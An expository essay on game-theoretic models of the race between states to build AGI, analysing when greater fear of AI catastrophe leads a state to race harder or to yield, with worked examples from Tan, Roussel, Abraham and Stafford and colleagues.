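# When greater fear of AI catastrophe makes a state race harder rather than yield

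## Racing, yielding and what a state fears

An AGI race is a competition between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. Most writers have in mind the race between the United States and China, which Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes as likely to intensify. The winner might gain a lasting military and economic lead, but the people who build AGI might also lose control of it, which would hurt the winner and the loser alike.

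In some models of the AI race, the state that fears AI catastrophe more races harder under certain conditions, although people commonly expect it to be the one that slows down.

A state races when it develops or deploys AGI faster than it would if safety were its only concern, in order to be first. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a government races by moving resources away from reducing risk, which gives it a better than even chance of finishing ahead of a rival that keeps to its normal pace. A state yields when it slows down or stops while the rival carries on. This differs from a pause that both sides agree to, in which neither has to watch the other pull ahead.

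Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reduce the race to three outcomes. They write about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but the outcomes are the same for AGI. A state can win safely, in which case it keeps control of its AI and gains supremacy. It can lose safely, in which case the rival wins without anyone losing control, and the loser may share some of the benefits. The third outcome is a catastrophe, a failure of advanced AI that harms both states, whoever caused it. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe in the same units. They allow that harm to exceed 1, since human extinction could be far worse than any victory is good.

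A few terms are enough to describe the choice each state faces.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Severity (D) | How bad a state judges the catastrophe to be, on a scale where the prize for winning is 1. If D is 10, catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. |
| Own risk | The probability of catastrophe if the state itself wins. |
| Rival risk | The probability of catastrophe if the rival wins. |
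| Chance of winning (q) | The probability that the state, and not its rival, gets to AGI first if both race. |
| Total risk | The probability of catastrophe whoever wins, given what both states do. |

Each state has to estimate all of these itself, and two governments watching the same race may reach very different numbers.

### What "more fearful" can mean

A government can become more fearful in at least three ways, which affect its choice differently. It may decide that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, which raises D without changing the probabilities. It may decide that AGI is harder to control no matter who builds it, which raises both own risk and rival risk. Or it may come to believe that its rival is careless and would run a higher risk of catastrophe than it would itself, which raises only rival risk.

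Suppose a government estimates a 10 percent risk of disaster if it wins the race and a 20 percent risk if its rival wins. A discouraging research result then raises both estimates by ten points. The gap stays the same, but winning is worth less because it now carries a one-in-five chance of disaster. If the government instead learns of sloppy testing in the rival's laboratories and raises only the rival's risk, from 20 to 40 percent, losing becomes much worse while the value of winning doesn't change.

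The effect of a rise in D is less obvious. With D at 10, the expected damage is 1 if the state wins and 2 if its rival does. With D at 50, those figures become 5 and 10, so the gap between winning and losing grows from 1 to 5. A government that thinks its rival only slightly less safe than itself can therefore care much more about who wins once it takes the catastrophe more seriously, even if its view of their relative safety hasn't changed.

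*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), one of the earlier attempts to apply game theory to AI competition between the United States and China, gives each state separate numbers for the harm from AI, the probability that its own AI turns out harmful, and the probability that its rival's does. Public evidence about fear rarely separates these beliefs. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity, an answer that could reflect any of the three.

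Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, drew a similar distinction for military fear, between how much a state will sacrifice for more security and how threatening it considers another state. After the First World War, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, gave up more for its own safety, and kept a larger army. The comparison with AI is limited because the danger in Jervis's cases comes from a rival that wants to attack or might come to want to. In an AGI race, a careless rival that wants only its own prosperity could still be the more dangerous winner.

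A state may also fear being beaten, as when fear of a German bomb helped to start the wartime atomic bomb project. Jervis thought the fear of exploitation by others was the strongest force behind arms competition. Fear of defeat is an obvious reason to race, but it is less clear why fear of catastrophe would lead a state to do so.

### Three standard games

Game theorists analyse a contest like this by comparing how each player ranks the possible results. If two states can each race or hold back, each state faces four results: both hold back, it races alone, it yields while the other races, or both race. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) sets out the rankings for three games that scholars of international relations have used heavily. Below are those rankings for one state in an AGI race.

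| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Yield alone |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Yield alone |
| Chicken | Race alone | Both hold back | Yield alone | Both race |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and get heavier sentences than if both had kept quiet. Two states with these preferences will race, although both would prefer that neither did.

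The assurance game differs only in the order of each side's top two outcomes. It is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who surround a stag. They all eat well if everyone stays at their post, but a hunter who suspects that another is about to chase a rabbit does better to chase one too. Restraint can last as long as each side trusts the other to keep to it.

Chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of each player's two worst outcomes. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does.

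Scholars disagree about which of these games an AGI race resembles. Advocates of racing usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject that view in *Against racing to AGI*, and Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, which is roughly the same as an assurance game. The answer depends partly on severity, because a large enough cost can reorder a state's preferences. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the shared cost of hurried AGI exceeds what a state could expect to gain by hurrying alone. Jervis described a different change, in which mutual conflict becomes so costly that both sides rank it last and the game becomes Chicken.

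### Why dread makes a driver swerve

The game of Chicken gives the clearest argument for the common expectation that greater fear makes a state yield. If both drivers swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the one who presses on gets 1. If both press on, they crash and each gets −D, where D > 1. Let p be the probability that the rival presses on.

A driver who presses on gets 1 with probability 1 − p and −D with probability p, for an expected payoff of (1 − p) − pD. A driver who swerves gets 0 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p, for an expected payoff of −p. The difference is 1 − pD, so pressing on is better when pD < 1.

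Suppose each driver thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other will press on. For a driver with D at 3, pressing on is worth 0.2 and swerving is worth −0.2, so this driver presses on. For a driver with D at 10, pressing on is worth −1.2 and swerving is still worth −0.2, so this driver swerves. The driver with D at 10 should swerve if the chance that the other will press on is above one in ten, and a driver with D at 100 should swerve if it is above one in a hundred.

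This does not quite settle who swerves, because it is stable for either driver to swerve while the other goes straight, once both expect it. But the driver who dreads the crash more will give way on weaker evidence that the other won't, so a rival who knows this has good reason to look stubborn. Jervis says the tactics states use to do this include commitment and pretending not to understand the situation. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) analyse the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time in *We haven't got but one more day*.

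### When giving way does not end the danger

The driving example assumes that either driver can prevent a collision by swerving, whatever the other does next. The driver who swerves loses only some pride. Similarly, the Soviet withdrawal of the missiles from Cuba removed the immediate cause for war.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, contrasts a nuclear standoff with an AGI race on this point. In a standoff where each side could retaliate, a state that waits survives, while a state that strikes first risks failing to disarm its adversary and suffering retaliation. Tan gives the prize needed to justify a first strike as (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of striking, π is the chance that the strike destroys the adversary's arsenal, and D is the damage if it does not. If π is one half, each unit added to D raises the required prize by one unit. Fear of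 war therefore holds the state back, because waiting is safe.

A state that yields in an AGI race may still be harmed, unlike a driver who swerves in a game of Chicken. The rival keeps building, and if its AGI fails, the failure harms both states.

Two more numbers bring this into the example. Let c be the risk of catastrophe if both states press on, and r the risk if only the rival does. If both press on, suppose that each is as likely to win the prize as to lose it, so that the gain of 1 and the loss of 1 cancel out and only the expected damage, cD, remains. A state that swerves alone now loses 1 as before, and on top of that it faces expected damage of rD. The comparison becomes:

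- Pressing on is worth (1 − p) − pcD.
- Swerving is worth −p − prD.
- Pressing on is better by 1 − pD(c − r), so it pays when 1 > pD(c − r).

Ordinary Chicken is the special case where c is 1 and r is 0, because a crash is certain if both drivers press on and impossible if one swerves. In every other case, the effect of D depends on the sign of c − r.

With p at one half and c at 20 percent, the effect of fear depends on r. If r is 10 percent, pressing on is better by 0.75 when D is 5 but worse by 1.5 when D is 50, so the more fearful state yields, much as in the driving example. If r is 20 percent, the same as c, pressing on is better by 1 whatever the value of D, so fear doesn't affect the choice. If r is 30 percent, pressing on is better by 1.25 when D is 5 and by 3.5 when D is 50, so greater fear of catastrophe gives the state a stronger reason to race.

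The example is deliberately simple. It leaves out the risk a state creates by continuing to race after its rival has yielded, which any full condition for racing to lower the total risk must include. Leaving it out makes racing look safer than it is, especially when the rival is likely to yield. The example does correctly show that a state deciding whether to yield has to compare two dangerous situations, and there are good reasons for ranking them either way. Competition may lead both sides to rush and cut their safety work, which would raise c. But if the state would run a lower risk than its rival, staying in the race gives the safer developer some chance of finishing first, which would lower c.

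Existing models differ on this, often because of an assumption that gets little discussion. Roussel and colleagues give a racing state a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a pausing state none. The risk is then 15 percent if both race. If one of two equally capable states pauses, it may still win, which carries no risk, so under one of their settings the overall risk falls to about 12 percent. The risk when both race (c) is therefore larger than the risk when one yields (r), and greater fear of catastrophe makes a state less inclined to race.

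*A Theory of International AI Coordination* also ranks the expected harm highest when both sides defect. In its numerical example of Chicken, a state that cooperates alone still expects 5.4 units of harm, most of it from the rival's project, against 9 if both defect. Another example has a much larger harm and a smaller benefit. The essay labels it a stag hunt, but under its printed payoffs each state would do better to hold back whatever the other did. This gives states a stronger reason for restraint than a stag hunt would, but it depends on the second racer adding a lot of danger.

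Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country creates the full shared danger, so a second adds nothing and c equals r. They note that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. If a state believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, as Tan allows, then letting the rival go first is the larger danger, so r exceeds c.

To predict what a state that fears an AI catastrophe will do, we first need to know whether a catastrophe is more or less likely if that state stops and its rival does not than if both keep racing.

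## The view that a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision

In David Tan's basic model of the race, a catastrophe is equally likely whether a state stops or keeps going. How severe the catastrophe would be, and how much the state fears it, therefore have no effect on the choice. Tan, a finance scholar at Macquarie University, first published the model in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region* and revised it in May 2026.

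Tan starts from a puzzle about investment. Economists often treat a risky project as an option that a firm can take up now or later, and great uncertainty usually makes waiting worthwhile. Even in a patent race, both firms may delay investing if the technology is unproven enough, an outcome economists call a "sleeping patent" equilibrium. AGI is about as uncertain as a project can be, yet Tan sees the United States and China speeding up their investment while acknowledging that it could end in disaster.

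Tan's explanation is that waiting normally protects a firm from its rival's mistakes. If a competitor rushes into a technology that fails, the competitor loses its money and the firm that waited loses nothing. A state that waits in an AGI race has no such protection.

### What the leader and the follower get

There are two states in the model. The first to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

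- V is the value of AGI that works safely. It rises and falls at random over time, much like a share price.
- I is the cost of the investment, which only the leader pays.
- S is the follower's share of V. Tan expects it to be close to 0, because the leader's AGI would let it dominate the follower in every field.
- π is the chance that the AGI is safe.
- D is the damage that a catastrophe does to each state. Here it is in the same units as V and I, so the prize is no longer fixed at 1.

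The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The leader collects its share of the prize with probability π, suffers the catastrophe with probability 1 − π, and pays I either way. The follower pays nothing and collects only its own share, but it suffers the same catastrophe with the same probability.

Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the advantage of leading, (1 − 2S)πV − I. D cancels out because the damage term is the same in both payoffs, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". A state is indifferent between leading and following when V equals I/((1 − 2S)π), which Tan calls the preemption threshold. As long as S is below one half, each state wants to be first once V rises above this threshold.

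With I = 10, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 50, the preemption threshold is 10/0.8, or 12.5. A π of 0.8 means a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, roughly the figure Tan cites from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and from Elon Musk. If V is 20, the leader expects to gain 16 from the prize, lose 10 to catastrophe and spend 10 on the investment, for a total of −4. The follower expects −10, so leading is better by 6 even though both payoffs are negative.

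If D doubles to 100, the leader expects −14 and the follower expects −20. Everyone is worse off, but leading is still better by 6.

Tan assumes that both states assign the same value to D, and lists this as a limitation. The assumption matters less than it may seem for which state races harder, because each state compares its own payoff from leading with its own payoff from following, so its own D cancels out regardless of what its rival believes. A state with D at 50 and a state with D at 100 would both want to be first once V passed 12.5. Tan also argues that D still cancels out with more than two players, since a catastrophe would hit all of them.

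The probability of catastrophe doesn't cancel. The threshold has π in its denominator because the leader collects the prize only if its AGI is safe. If both states think AGI has only a 50 percent chance of being safe, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, and at 20 percent it rises to 50. Greater fear can therefore still slow the race if it means that states think everyone is less likely to control AGI.

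But this effect is weak when the prize is enormous. With V at 1,000 and I at 10, leading beats following as long as the chance of safety is above 1 percent. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a plain-language version of the argument, concludes that the rational move is to ignore the risk. In this model, that conclusion is right about the catastrophe's severity but only approximately right about its probability, and then only when the prize is very large.

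The distinction also matters for what Tan calls "warning shots", AI disasters too small to end the race by themselves, such as a market crash caused by trading software. Tan thinks such an accident would change little, although many people expect it to frighten governments into cooperating. Tan's reason is that governments would raise their estimates of D, which cancels. But an accident could also convince both governments that AGI is harder to control than they had thought. That would lower π and raise the threshold, so Tan's conclusion holds only for accidents that change beliefs about severity alone.

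### Racing at a loss

The preemption threshold tells us when a state would rather lead than follow. It doesn't tell us whether deploying AGI is worth doing at all. For that, Tan asks when the leader's payoff is above zero, and gets a second threshold:

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

This is the survival threshold, and here D does not cancel. With the same numbers as before, the threshold is (10 + 10)/0.8, or 25. In the "suicide region" between 12.5 and 25, each state wants to deploy first even though it expects to lose by doing so.

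The name makes the states sound less rational than they are in the model. At V = 20, a state that deploys AGI gets −4, less than the 0 each state would get if nobody deployed. But neither state can bring about that outcome alone. Each must choose between −4 from deploying and −10 from holding back, so deploying is the rational choice.

Tan then considers a social planner who decides for both states and adds their payoffs together. The follower's share cancels out because it only moves value from one state to the other, so the total is πV − 2(1 − π)D − I. The planner counts the damage twice because both states suffer it. Deployment is worthwhile for the pair once V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 37.5 in the example.

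At V = 30, for instance, the leader expects to gain 4 and the follower expects to lose 10, so together they are 6 worse off than if neither had deployed. A state can expect to gain from deploying and still deploy too early, because it ignores the risk to the other state. Tan's planner counts only the two states, and counting the damage to everyone else would raise the threshold further.

| Threshold for V | D = 50 | D = 100 |
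|---|---|---|
| Preemption: a state would rather lead than follow | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Survival: the leader expects a gain | 25 | 37.5 |
| Social planner: the two states together expect a gain | 37.5 | 62.5 |

The suicide region runs from 12.5 to 25 when D is 50, and from 12.5 to 37.5 when D is 100. Tan correctly concludes that the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, but the formula in Proposition 3 of the revised paper has a sign error. When S is 0, the width is (1 − π)D/π. The condition on D in Proposition 2 gives the correct boundary only when S is 0.

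A larger D widens the region but leaves its lower edge where it is. The state wants to be first at the same value of V as before, and the only change is that it would now be racing at a loss over a wider range of values. In this basic form, the model therefore explains why fear of a catastrophe might fail to stop a race, but not why fear would speed one up.

Tan's chart puts the current race between the United States and China inside the suicide region. Tan says that D and π can't be observed in practice, so the placement is only an illustration.

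In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the market passes a certain size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it might as well take part and hope to win. This is Tan's reasoning applied to companies, and it depends on the same belief that others will carry on regardless.

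### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

Tan distinguishes an AGI race from a nuclear standoff by what a state gets if it waits. The payoff from a nuclear first strike looks just like the leader's payoff in an AGI race, but Tan sets the payoff from waiting in a nuclear standoff at 0, because a state that doesn't attack survives.

The prize that would justify a strike therefore has the same formula as the survival threshold with S at 0, and the same numbers also give 25. Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, which in practice would be far lower against a well-protected arsenal. At π = 0.1, the required prize is 550 when D is 50 and 1,000 when D is 100.

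Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a more concrete reason for the difference. A state can build nuclear weapons and keep them unused, ready for retaliation. For people worried about losing control of AGI, building it and "firing" it are the same act. A state that has held back therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeds in building it.

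Still, part of the contrast arises because Tan assumes that when a state waits, its rival also waits in the nuclear case but deploys in the AGI case. A state that held back while its enemy launched a nuclear strike would not get 0 either.

The essay's own example of nuclear deterrence includes this possibility. If both sides refrain from attacking, each gets 0. A side that attacks while the other refrains gets −2, because the other retaliates. But a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, getting −4 instead of −5, because it may destroy some of the enemy's weapons. Nuclear restraint in this example is an assurance game, so it too depends on what each side expects of the other.

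Tan could reply that nuclear states have good reason to expect restraint from each other, since each knows the other would suffer retaliation. No equivalent threat holds back a state that is about to deploy AGI. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it makes the result depend on how a rival would behave if the state waited, as well as on how far the damage would spread.

### Would the rival go ahead anyway?

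In 1942, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, was alarmed to hear that a nuclear explosion might set off the oceans or the atmosphere. He later recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) includes the story. Compton treated defeat as a way to avoid the catastrophe, a possibility that Tan's model rules out. If Germany had been about to test its own bomb, with the same chance of igniting the atmosphere, accepting defeat would not have avoided the risk.

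But Germany might not have gone ahead. Polborn also cites the memoirs of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who wrote that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star and that such worries contributed to the decision not to pursue the weapon.

D cancels only if the rival deploys at the same moment as the state would have done, with AGI that is just as safe. The state's restraint then gives no one more time. This fits poorly with another part of Tan's model, in which more time makes AGI safer. Tan sets π equal to 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research improves safety. Under this formula, if some period of research brings the chance of safety to 80 percent, twice that period would bring it to 96 percent.

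Suppose a state held back and its rival, feeling less pressure, took the longer period. With D at 50, the state's expected loss from following would fall from 10 to 2, and it would want to lead only if V were above 22.5, up from 12.5. With D at 100, the threshold would be 32.5, so the severity of the catastrophe would again affect the decision, this time in favour of restraint.

The rival might also not deploy at all. Let w be the chance that it goes ahead anyway, with the same safety, if the state holds back. Keep S at 0, and count the outcome as 0 if neither deploys. Holding back is then worth −w(1 − π)D, and the state prefers to lead only if V is above (I + (1 − w)(1 − π)D)/π. With I at 10 and π at 0.8, the thresholds are:

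| Chance that the rival goes ahead anyway (w) | D = 50 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90 percent | 13.75 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50 percent | 18.75 | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0 percent | 25 | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The top row is Tan's preemption threshold and the bottom row is the survival threshold. Tan's threshold is a good approximation when D is modest and the rival will almost certainly deploy. When D is very large, even a one-in-ten chance that the rival would hold back triples the prize needed to justify going first. Tan's result is therefore least reliable for the catastrophes that worry people most, such as human extinction.

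*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler set of payoffs. If the rival builds, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between building and holding back, and a state does better to build too. If the rival doesn't build, the harm counts in full, so with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, a state would prefer to hold back as long as the catastrophe was more than four times as bad as winning was good.

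In the revised paper, Tan defends the model by saying that it describes a race already under way. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, with which Tan compares it, both states can still choose restraint at the start. Tan thinks the United States and China have passed that point. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay also quotes, gave a reason to agree in 2024, when he argued that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable because either side could so easily break out of it.

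The defence is strongest near the end of a race. If a rival is about to switch on a finished system, the state cannot make that system safer by changing its own programme, so D cancels. The defence is weaker in earlier years, when a government is deciding how much to spend or how much testing to require. Two countries can both be investing heavily even though each would slow down if the other did.

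Tan accepts part of this when discussing monitoring. If a state could verify that its rival could not deploy for a long time, it would stop worrying about being second and wait until V passed the survival threshold. In the example, the threshold would go from 12.5 back to 25, and it would rise with D. Tan expects this restraint to end once the rival gets close. A state that saw it was about to lose might then deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat.

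It also matters whether rivals respond to restraint. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to more safety work and a slower pace should lead its competitors to slow down too. The commitment has to be credible because competitors would have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly break its promise.

Polborn's earlier model is closer to Tan's, but severity still affects the decision. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, and a catastrophe follows if the most reckless player crosses a limit that nobody knows in advance. A player that is stricter than its most reckless rival gains nothing in safety, so it does better to loosen its restrictions until they match, much as Tan would predict. Loosening them further adds danger, so the severity of the catastrophe is a reason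 to stop there.

As a result, Polborn's model always has an equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible. It may also have safer equilibria, which last because nobody wants to be the first to add to the risk. These safer equilibria disappear if looser restrictions give a decisive enough advantage in the contest. A state in Tan's winner-takes-all race might well gain that much by loosening its restrictions, but this depends on how much a small lead is worth.

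Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking a race. If they are right, an American government that assumes China will race whatever the United States does is using the top row of the table when it should be using a lower one. It could also make its assumption come true by convincing China that the United States will not wait.

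Even when a rival is certain to deploy, the two damage terms cancel only if both states' AGI is equally safe. If a state thinks its own is safer, the terms no longer match. Tan calls the difference the saviour premium, an extra incentive to be first that grows with D.

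## The view that yielding to a careless rival raises the danger

Suppose a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent if it builds AGI first and at 40 percent if its rival does. Letting the rival finish first would double the danger to the government's own people. The worse the government thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it has to gain by winning.

Tan calls this motive "benevolent preemption" and notes that several heads of AI companies have used it to defend their own part in the race. Adding it to the basic model only requires replacing the single chance of safety, π, with two of the state's estimates, π_self for the chance that its own AGI would be safe and π_rival for the chance that its rival's would be. V, I and D mean the same as before. Tan sets the follower's share of the prize at zero.

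### The saviour premium

The derivation compares what the state expects from leading with what it expects from following.

- If the state leads, it expects π_self V − (1 − π_self)D − I.
- If it follows, it expects −(1 − π_rival)D.
- Subtracting the second from the first gives π_self V − (1 − π_self)D − I + (1 − π_rival)D.
- The two terms in D combine to D[(1 − π_rival) − (1 − π_self)], which simplifies to D(π_self − π_rival).
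- The advantage of leading is therefore π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The last term, the saviour premium, is the expected damage that the state avoids by taking its rival's place. It equals the severity of the catastrophe, D, multiplied by the gap between the rival's risk and the state's own. If both states are equally safe, the gap is zero and D cancels.

Setting the advantage to zero gives the new preemption threshold:

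V = [I − D(π_self − π_rival)]/π_self

With I = 10, π_self = 0.8 and π_rival = 0.6, the threshold is 10/0.8, or 12.5, when D is 0. If D is 20, the premium is 4 and the threshold falls to 6/0.8, or 7.5. If D is 50, the premium is 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the threshold falls to zero and the state is willing to deploy for no prize. If D is above 50, the state would rather bear that cost to deploy an AGI worthless to it than let the rival go first.

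| Severity (D) | Saviour premium | Leading beats following if V is above | Leading brings an expected gain if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 25 |

The last column is the survival threshold from the basic model. It still rises with D because a leading state still risks causing the catastrophe itself, so the suicide region between the two thresholds now widens at both ends as D grows. With V at 20 and D at 50, a state expects −4 from leading, the same as when its rival was equally safe. But it now expects −20 from following instead of −10, so its advantage from leading grows from 6 to 16.

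The threshold reaches zero when D equals I divided by the safety gap. With a gap of 20 percentage points, that happens at a D of 50. With a gap of one point, it happens at a D of 1,000, which is very high for an ordinary disaster but perhaps not for human extinction. So a state that dreads the catastrophe enough has sufficient reason to race even if it thinks its rival is only slightly less careful. This makes the argument powerful, but a small error in judging the rival could change the decision.

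### Paying to keep a weapon from someone else

Long before the AGI race, economists studied buyers who pay for something they don't want. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) begins with the nuclear arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union, which included 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for these ageing weapons, but both were afraid of who else might get them. In 1994, as Ukraine disarmed, the United States provided $350 million in economic aid, $350 million for dismantling the weapons, and a further $200 million, while Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

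Jehiel and colleagues studied sales in which a losing buyer suffers harm that depends on who wins. A buyer can't avoid this harm by staying out of the sale. The most it will pay is therefore the value of the good to itself plus the harm it would suffer if the good went to the buyer it fears most.

Suppose one country values a weapon at 1 but would suffer a loss of 10 if its neighbour got it. The neighbour values the weapon at 5 and doesn't mind who else has it. The first country will pay up to 11 and the neighbour only up to 5, so the weapon goes to the country that has less use for it. Similarly, a state in Tan's model may deploy AGI mainly to stop its rival from doing so.

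A country that buys a missile can end the danger by locking it away or taking it apart, but a state that wins an AGI race by deploying AGI still runs its own risk of catastrophe. The saviour premium therefore depends on the gap between the state's own risk and its rival's, rather than on the rival's risk alone.

The other difference is that the auction has a seller, who can decide that nobody gets the good. Suppose each country in the example would lose 10 if the other had the weapon. The seller then earns the most, 20, by keeping the weapon and charging each country 10 for doing so. Selling it to the neighbour would earn only 15, because the first country would no longer pay for protection. Jehiel and colleagues show that the seller does best to keep the good whenever the harm that each buyer's ownership would do to the others exceeds what the good is worth to that buyer. They see Ukraine's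 disarmament as a case of this kind.

Fear therefore led the United States and Russia to pay Ukraine to give up its weapons, and neither had to take them for itself. This was possible because Ukraine controlled the arsenal and could credibly give it up. In an AGI race each state builds its own system, so paying one state to stop would not keep the others from building AGI. The states could still pay each other to hold back, but each would need some assurance that the other was doing so.

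### Which fears make the state race harder

The saviour premium grows when a state becomes more afraid of the catastrophe or of its rival's carelessness. In the example with D at 20, raising the state's estimate of the rival's risk from 40 to 60 percent lowers the threshold from 7.5 to 2.5.

The effect is less clear if the state decides that AGI is more dangerous whoever builds it. If it adds ten points to both estimates, making them 30 and 50 percent, the gap stays the same, but the state is less likely to collect the prize, so the threshold rises slightly, from 7.5 to about 8.6. If it doubles both estimates, to 40 and 80 percent, the gap also doubles and the threshold falls to about 3.3. Two officials could therefore read the same research and agree that AGI was more dangerous than they had thought, but draw opposite conclusions about whether to hurry.

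Tan predicts that a warning shot would speed up a race between states that each think themselves safer. If such an accident raised D from 20 to 50, the threshold in the example would fall from 7.5 to zero. This prediction depends on where the accident happens, because a serious failure in a state's own laboratories could make that state doubt that it was the safer developer, and the premium would shrink.

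The premium is negative for a state that believes it is the more dangerous developer. With π_self at 0.6 and π_rival at 0.8, the threshold rises from 16.7 when D is 0 to 33.3 when D is 50, so this state becomes more willing to let its rival lead as its fear of catastrophe grows. Tan's result therefore applies to states that fear AGI and trust themselves with it more than they trust their rival.

Greater fear favours racing only if the rival is also likely enough to deploy. Let w again be the chance that the rival deploys if the state holds back. The expected damage from holding back is then w(1 − π_rival)D, and greater severity favours racing only if w times the rival's risk exceeds the state's own risk. With a rival risk of 40 percent and an own risk of 20 percent, w must be above one half. If the state puts w at only 30 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 12 percent if it holds back and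 20 percent if it deploys. A more fearful state would then be more inclined to wait, even though the rival's deployment would be twice as risky as its own.

### Ending the race before a laggard cuts corners

Tan assumes that the rival will deploy. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) built a model in which each state chooses when to deploy, and waiting gives it time to learn how to make the technology safer.

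Two states compete to be the first to deploy a risky technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see, and a fixed chance of moving up a level at the end of every round. In each round, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. A state at level 2 could deploy a level 2 version, which is powerful but poorly understood, or a level 1 version, which is weaker but safer because the state knows more than it needs to build it.

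Deploying the most capable version available carries a disaster risk of δ0, while deploying one a level lower carries a smaller risk, δ1. An attempt may also fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of disaster or failure. If both states deploy in the same round, the one with the more capable version goes first, and if it wins, the other does not deploy.

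In a disaster, both states get −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity. Losing to a friendly country might be only slightly worse than winning, while losing to a bitter rival might be nearly as bad as a disaster, though never worse.

Enmity largely determines whether a state that has fallen behind will take risks. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader has a fair chance of winning honestly. A lagging state is dangerous when it hates the thought of losing and its less advanced technology still has a decent chance of working. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can achieve the same performance with less risk. A close race can therefore be safer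 than one with a clear leader.

A simplified version of the game shows how such a laggard affects the leader. Suppose the leader is at level 2 and has a one-in-four chance of reaching level 3 after each round, while the laggard stays at level 1. The other numbers are in the range that Stafford and colleagues use in their own charts:

| Version deployed | Disaster | Wins the race | Fails harmlessly |
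|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's most capable version | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| Leader's cautious version | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Laggard's only version | 20% | 30% | 50% |

If the laggard holds back, the leader can wait until it reaches level 3 and then win without any danger. But suppose the leader expects the laggard to deploy in every round. The race then ends as follows:

| What the leader does each round | Disaster | Leader wins | Laggard wins |
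|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until it reaches level 3 | 32% | 20% | 48% |
| Deploys its cautious version | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Deploys its most capable version | 21% | 77% | 2% |

A leader that waits gives the laggard repeated chances to cause a disaster. Deploying the leader's most capable version carries a 20 percent chance of disaster, but it usually ends the race at once, so the total risk falls from 32 to 21 percent. Even a leader that didn't mind losing would deploy it to reduce the chance of a disaster. Stafford and colleagues find that leaders in their full model sometimes take more risk for this reason, and they compare the incentive to that of a state that attacks preventively because it expects its position to get worse.

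A leader may instead wait, which gives it more time to master the technology but also gives the laggard more time to catch up. Stafford and colleagues find that a leader can choose to hold off altogether if it expects both states to deploy only cautious versions once they are level, because it then has less to fear from being caught.

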